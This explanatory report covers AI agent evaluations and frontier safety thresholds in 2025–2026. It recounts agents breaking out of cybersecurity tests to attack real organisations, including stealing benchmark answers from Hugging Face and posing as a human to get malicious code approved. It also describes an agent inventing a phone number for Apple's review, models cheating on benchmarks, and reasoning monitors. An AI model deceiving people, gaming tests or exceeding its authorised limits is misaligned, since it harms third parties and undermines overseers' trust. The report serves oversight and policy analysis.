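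For the first CRUX test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing the code was easier than the other steps, which included signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in forms and passing Apple's review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The app is now publicly available.

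The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app. The agent spent the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A benchmark that reported only success and total cost would have made app development look about 40 times as expensive as it was. According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for the review process. Nobody had set out to test its honesty, and an automatic check for a published app would have missed this.

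Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate ability when developers can train models on very similar tasks, and understate it when an agent fails because of a usage limit or an awkward button. Letting a person remove such obstacles gives a better idea of the most an agent can do, but makes it harder to tell how much the agent did on its own. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators to document every intervention.

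The method's main weakness is its sample of one. An agent that succeeds on its only attempt could still have a true success rate as low as 5 percent. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models, since luck may matter more than the difference between two agents. The internet also changes, so a repeat a year later is a different test. By then an agent might find someone else's account of the same task.

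A single success is most useful as a warning. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon submit large numbers of worthless apps. At $25 per app, a spammer could afford many failures, so Apple could start preparing without knowing whether agents succeed 5 or 95 percent of the time.

In other open-world evaluations, agents have built a compiler for about $20,000 and run a small office shop with real customers and money. Across these projects, agents did well on long programming tasks when they had good support software. They were much weaker at using a screen and mouse, where their time horizons were 10 to 100 times shorter than for work in text. Most of the published accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, and few outsiders have checked them.

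### The incidents of summer 2026

Three disclosures in July and August provide a different kind of check, because they describe models causing or attempting harm that nobody had planned. All the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, so the models had been told to hack something, and they often had fewer restrictions than the models customers use. The incidents show what can happen when such a test has effects outside the test environment, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

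In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Indian Express reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an undisclosed model, and that they took benchmark answers from the site. OpenAI said it had given the models broader capabilities than usual because the exercise was meant to test their hacking skills. On 26 August METR published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

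Earlier tests had already indicated this capability. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, but the result still made a successful attack on a real company plausible.

Tests had also given some warning of the behaviour. In June, Sol cheated enough on METR's tasks that estimates of its time horizon ranged from 11 to 270 hours. AISI's study of cheating, published in July, found that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs. Stealing the answers to a benchmark is an extreme form of cheating, but readers of those results would probably have expected a distorted score rather than a break-in at another company. OpenAI's test with a planted flag, in which Sol attacked forbidden software in more than half of the runs, appeared only in September.

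Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. It found three in which models had reached the internet from the test environments of outside companies and gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments. Capability tests had again indicated that models had the skill to gain such access, since Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated attack in April.

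It is less clear what the three cases show about the models' behaviour. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes this and attacks a real system may be following its instructions as it understands them. The relevant tendency is whether a model stops when it sees signs that a target is real, which the rates in AISI's cheating study don't measure. People caused the misconfiguration, and no test of the model could have predicted it.

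Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. A safety test of 1,000 similar runs would have had only a 2 percent chance of catching one. That rate is hard to interpret because most of the runs may not have had an open connection to real systems. If only 300 did, models broke into a real system in 1 percent of the runs where they could. A company that wants others to learn from such a review should publish both the total number of runs and the number with an open connection.

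AISI disclosed its own case in early August. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst incident, an agent created false online identities and posed as a human to get someone's approval for malicious code. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that the actions had failed, that AISI had stopped them quickly, and that the public had no access to the versions involved.

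AISI was better placed than most to expect trouble, because its earlier study of cheating had recorded attacks on systems that weren't the target. It has since reported unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs with internet access, or 8 percent. In the earlier study, 8 to 14 percent of runs involved attempted cheating. The two rates count different acts, so their similarity may be a coincidence, but the earlier study had at least shown that rule-breaking would not be rare. It had not predicted the deception of real people, which Narayan described as new behaviour.

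Anthropic found its three incidents by searching old records, and a company that never made such a search would have had none to report. The published cases are therefore a poor basis for comparing developers, since a longer list may partly reflect a more thorough search.

### Errors in both directions

Benchmarks overstated how far a company could rely on agents to do research unsupervised. After adjusting for the people METR timed, a gap of roughly two to eight times remains between benchmark and real-world horizons. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, models would close this gap in 4 to 12 months, so the error would mainly affect when a company could let its agents work unsupervised. But the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI barely grew between March and October. If growth stays that slow, closing the gap could take much longer.

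Scores on hacking tests came closer to what happened in practice. The larger error was treating cheating as a measurement problem, when the same models could cheat by attacking someone else's systems. Testers set the boundary of the test and counted what happened inside it, but the harm came from agents that crossed the boundary and from settings that left it open. Tests that cover only a sealed environment will tend to miss both.

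For biological weapons, there are no comparable field data to compare with the test results. The absence of a known attack carried out with a model's help is weak evidence that the tests exaggerate the danger, because few people attempt such attacks and developers block many dangerous requests. It is equally weak evidence that the safeguards work. Investigators would need to learn what a would-be attacker had asked a model, what it answered and whether the answer helped, and the developer would hold most of those records.

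## Decisions and thresholds: what the results have led to

Developers rely on the thresholds in their safety policies to decide how to release a model, because they can't wait for records of real attacks. In 2025 and 2026 several models came close enough to a threshold for their developers to act, and those cases show how much test results influenced the decisions.

### How three companies define their thresholds

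The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as of November 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | CB-1: help with known weapons. CB-2: help with novel ones | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make novel ones, or completes the work without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
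| Cyber | Not among the core threats in its risk reports | High: removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale. Critical: breaks into many well-defended systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or the company's pace of progress doubles | High: worth a strong mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: full automation, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Has sped up AI progress substantially, or could automate any Google team that improves AI algorithms |

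OpenAI promises not to deploy a model above a threshold until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that a High rating in biology or cyber triggers security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse if outsiders will use the model. It adds that OpenAI had not yet specified what a Critical rating would trigger. Google DeepMind requires a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, called a safety case, which one of its governance bodies must approve before release.

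Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans for highly automated research include recording all critical development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and submitting its risk reports to outside review. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic cautions that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

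The companies also disagree about which dangers need a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. He understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice.

### One pace of progress, different answers

Even where all three companies have a threshold, the same model can be above one and below another. Suppose AI tools help each researcher at a company as much as a good engineer would, but the company's models improve only 1.3 times as fast as before because experiments still take as long as they did. The tools would meet OpenAI's High definition but not Anthropic's threshold, which requires the pace of improvement to double.

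If the pace doubled and AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, the company would reach Anthropic's threshold. It would still be far from the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical definition. Whether it reached Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on what counts as "substantially".

No conversion factor can fix this, because the definitions cover different things. OpenAI's High level concerns the help that one person gets, while Anthropic's doubling concerns progress across a series of models. Anthropic's February 2026 policy could be read as referring to doubled productivity among researchers, so Anthropic (2026) specified in April that it meant a doubled rate of progress in overall capabilities. The two can differ a lot. When METR studied Anthropic, staff reported 12-fold gains in their own productivity while the pace of progress roughly doubled.

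A statement that a model "has not crossed the AI research threshold" means little without the company's name and the version of its policy. Regulators who want to compare companies would need the underlying measurements.

### Biology: acting because a danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the first time it had used them. These safeguards protect against theft of the model's weights and misuse for weapons. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

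Anthropic had not concluded that the model was over that threshold. The uplift measured in its weapons-planning trial was 2.53 times, below the 2.8 times that it considered acceptable. On that result alone, the weaker safeguards would have been enough. But the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed them only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, and Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule the danger out.

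This was a sound use of weak evidence. The trial was too small to show that the uplift was acceptable, and the rule rightly required more protection when this was uncertain. However, Anthropic could still adjust the standard that the threshold triggered, and about a week earlier it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic later took a similar approach to its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

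That February, Anthropic also argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. An outside review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but the disagreement shows how much rested on staff judgement.

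### Cyber: from planning for High to finding Critical

OpenAI's cyber decisions followed a rapid rise in scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that on one set of capture-the-flag exercises, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. OpenAI said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High. It had taken the same approach to biology in June 2025, a month before it rated ChatGPT Agent High in that field.

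On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. No percentage on a hacking exercise corresponds directly to that description, so someone has to judge whether the exercises are close enough to such systems.

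While still unsure, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that lacked its stricter security controls. It also set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt dangerous actions, including during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave two reasons for urgency, the attack on Hugging Face and the early results for Astra. The attack did not involve Astra, but it may have influenced the company as much as Astra's scores did.

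After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company began to release the model two days later with stronger safeguards. Its policy permits this if the safeguards are good enough, but the company had still been deciding what counted as good enough at this level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework now that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. An engineer would want to settle the required action before the test, when nobody yet knows which answer would delay a product.

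### GPT-6.1 Astra: a propensity result stops a release

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to press reports, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI's High and Critical levels cover only capabilities, so no published threshold required the company to withhold the model. OpenAI gave no failure rate or pass mark for alignment, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a fixed target or worried the people who read the results. That makes the case hard to use as a precedent, but it is still strong evidence that propensity tests can affect a decision, because withholding a finished model costs a company far more than adding filters to one.

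OpenAI has since made its process more formal. A model passes through three stages: research in a sealed environment, use by employees, and release to customers. It needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI has specified who decides and when, but it has not published how much misbehaviour a model may show and still advance.

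### Similar hacking skill, different releases

In April 2026 AISI found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had similar hacking skills, including on AISI's simulated corporate network. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests, and let vetted users do more through its Trusted Access programme.

Two careful companies could reach these decisions from the same score, because harm also depends on who has access and how well the safeguards work, which a capability test doesn't measure. If 10,000 would-be attackers can use a model and its safeguards stop 99 percent of them, 100 still get help. A restricted model may reach only a few attackers, but a single leak could undo the restriction. Wide access also helps more defenders find flaws before attackers do.

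The decision on GPT-5.5 therefore depended on the safeguards, which AISI had broken in six hours and could not retest in their final form. According to OpenAI, outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim concluded that no developer should make such a decision alone.

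Hashim avoided calling GPT-5.5 dangerous and noted that OpenAI could also ban suspicious accounts. He didn't present Anthropic as an example to follow either, because a leak involving Mythos that week had raised doubts about its security. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in an interview that "fear-based marketing" was an effective way to justify keeping AI under the control of a few people. Altman has a commercial interest in that view, but he is right that a restriction isn't automatically safer or more honest.

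Hashim's argument about who decides is stronger than any conclusion about which company was right. Nobody had published how much safeguard failure would be acceptable at this level of skill, so even perfect test results could not have settled the disagreement.

### Has Anthropic's pace of progress doubled?

Under Anthropic's policy, the pace of progress has doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. METR estimated that the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true figure reaches the threshold of 2 is about 40 percent.

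In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded from METR's report and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the threshold "has already been crossed". Her reading is reasonable, because METR's overall judgement was a doubling and the policy doesn't require certainty. But METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, so a careful reader could also have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

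The choice of baseline matters as much as the interval. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. METR guesses that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, a pace of 1.9 is only about 1.6 times what the company would have managed without AI. The same measurement could count as nearly a doubling or as well short of one, depending on the baseline.

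Anthropic itself had been close to the threshold for months. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration below a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but described a true figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July, the date the report covered.

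Anthropic's answer appeared in the documents for its planned sale of shares. Zinner compared the successive versions:

- On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

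A day before the last filing, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, which covers the company's direction rather than a single model. The policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

Anthropic agreed with Cotra that it had reached the threshold, but for a different reason. Using a forecast makes sense for an early warning, because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research has happened, but it also makes the decision much harder to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it was forecasting, how large a speed-up it expected or by what date. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

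Crossing the threshold doesn't mean a catastrophe is near. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. After METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Anthropic now requires a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances the frontier may work on future models, except for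 safety research. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and he didn't present it as required by the threshold.

### What a decision rule has to say about uncertainty

A threshold of 2 needs a rule for cases where the true value could be on either side of it. Here are three possible rules, assuming that METR's interval scales in proportion to the estimate.

| Rule | Estimate at which the company must act | Result at 1.9 |
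|---|---|---|
| Act unless the interval lies wholly below 2 | About 1.4 | Act |
| Act when the central estimate reaches 2 | 2.0 | Don't act yet |
| Act only when the interval lies wholly above 2 | About 2.5 | Don't act yet |

All three rules use the same threshold and data, yet they would trigger at very different times. A developer that hasn't chosen one in advance can pick whichever suits it once it sees the result. The rule also has to specify the baseline, the models that count and the person who makes the final judgement. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the criteria for acceptable risk in established risk management are set at the planning stage, before anyone analyses a particular risk.

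A safety margin is another way to deal with uncertainty, but it also needs evidence. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that margin, because it could not make confident predictions with its techniques, and that it had relied on rough estimates.

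Suppose a developer believes its new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. The developer's test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test would flag 160 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, and it would clear 40 dangerous models and 720 safe ones.

- After a clear result, the risk is 40/(40 + 720), or about 5 percent.
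- After a flag, the risk is 160/(160 + 80), or about 67 percent.

Whether a 5 percent probability of danger is low enough depends on the cost of adding safeguards, C, and the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them, L. If the safeguards work perfectly, the developer should add them whenever the probability of danger p satisfies p × L > C, or p > C/L. When the harm is 10 times the cost of safeguards, the cut-off is 10 percent, so the developer can release the model without them after a clear result. When the harm is 100 times the cost, the cut-off is 1 percent, so the developer should add safeguards even after a clear result and the test can't change the decision.

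The next table shows what share of dangerous models the test would have to flag for a negative result to justify release without safeguards, if it still wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe models.

| Harm divided by cost of safeguards | Highest acceptable risk | Dangerous models the test must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 1% | 96.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.6% |

Proving such accuracy would be difficult. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test catches at least 96.4 percent of dangerous models, a tester would have to run it on about 81 models known to be dangerous, and the test would have to catch every one. In practice, the tester would have to use stand-ins, such as password-locked models.

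If a second test of the same quality also clears the model, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the risk falls to about 1.2 percent. If both teams use the same poor prompt, the second clear result may add almost nothing. The remaining risk also depends on the starting estimate. With a 50 percent prior, one clear result leaves an 18 percent risk. As models approach a threshold, the prior rises, so developers need better tests to get the same reassurance.

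This calculation helps explain the companies' choices. Filtering weapons requests is a small burden compared with the harm of a biological attack, so it made sense for Anthropic to add filters on weak evidence. Stopping all training is a much larger burden, and a company will want stronger evidence first. A good policy could set several steps for the same capability, with minor precautions at a low probability of danger and a pause at a higher one. Estimates of L and p would be rough, but writing them down would let outsiders see which assumption they disagree with.

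### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its earlier policies, Anthropic pledged to stop training or deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It removed the pledge in a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* gives competition as one reason. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Another reason is that models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the science of evaluation could not show whether they had crossed them. Anthropic had difficulty that same month ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, which supports this account.

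Critics replied that people had relied on the pledge. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic, answering Holden Karnofsky, recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Karnofsky had written a report recommending "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a given step if a model shows a given capability.

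The competitive argument has some force, since a pause by one company wouldn't stop the others. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the pledge. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic removed this one just as its models were nearing the thresholds. Uncertain tests were also a weak reason to remove the pledge, because Anthropic could have kept it and stated how much uncertainty would trigger a pause.

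In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it later used that freedom to delay training. But outsiders still can't predict from any test result whether it will pause. Customers, competitors and governments could have planned around a pledge to pause with a clear trigger.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce the risks. The evaluations must include adversarial tests. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice must also define in advance which risks they will accept, with a safety margin for the limits of their tests and safeguards. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. This is closer to a decision rule than most company policies, but the code doesn't set the size of the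 margin, and the company is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. OpenAI (2026) responded to the European and Californian rules with a separate Frontier Governance Framework and continued to base its decisions on its Preparedness Framework.

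Neither set of rules sets a score that would bar a release. Regulators can penalise a company for skipping an evaluation or misreporting the result, but they would find it harder to challenge a poor judgement that the company had documented properly. Leaving out a fixed score may be sensible while tests are this uncertain, since it could be obsolete within months. The laws could still require companies to state the error rates of their tests and the probability of danger at which they would act.

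Amodei now wants Congress to go further and require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a new model may help build its successors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan depends entirely on the regulator, and that large companies would end up writing the rules. A fixed wait wouldn't depend on a disputed test score, but it would help only if evaluators had enough access to use the time well.

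OpenAI proposed shared capability limits hours after Amodei's essay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a limit. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

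perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor would have a lower perplexity.

Perplexity has a much smaller sampling error than a set of 40 hacking exercises, because a text can contain millions of tokens, but it is far less directly connected to harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' values as a first contribution to a common measure, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
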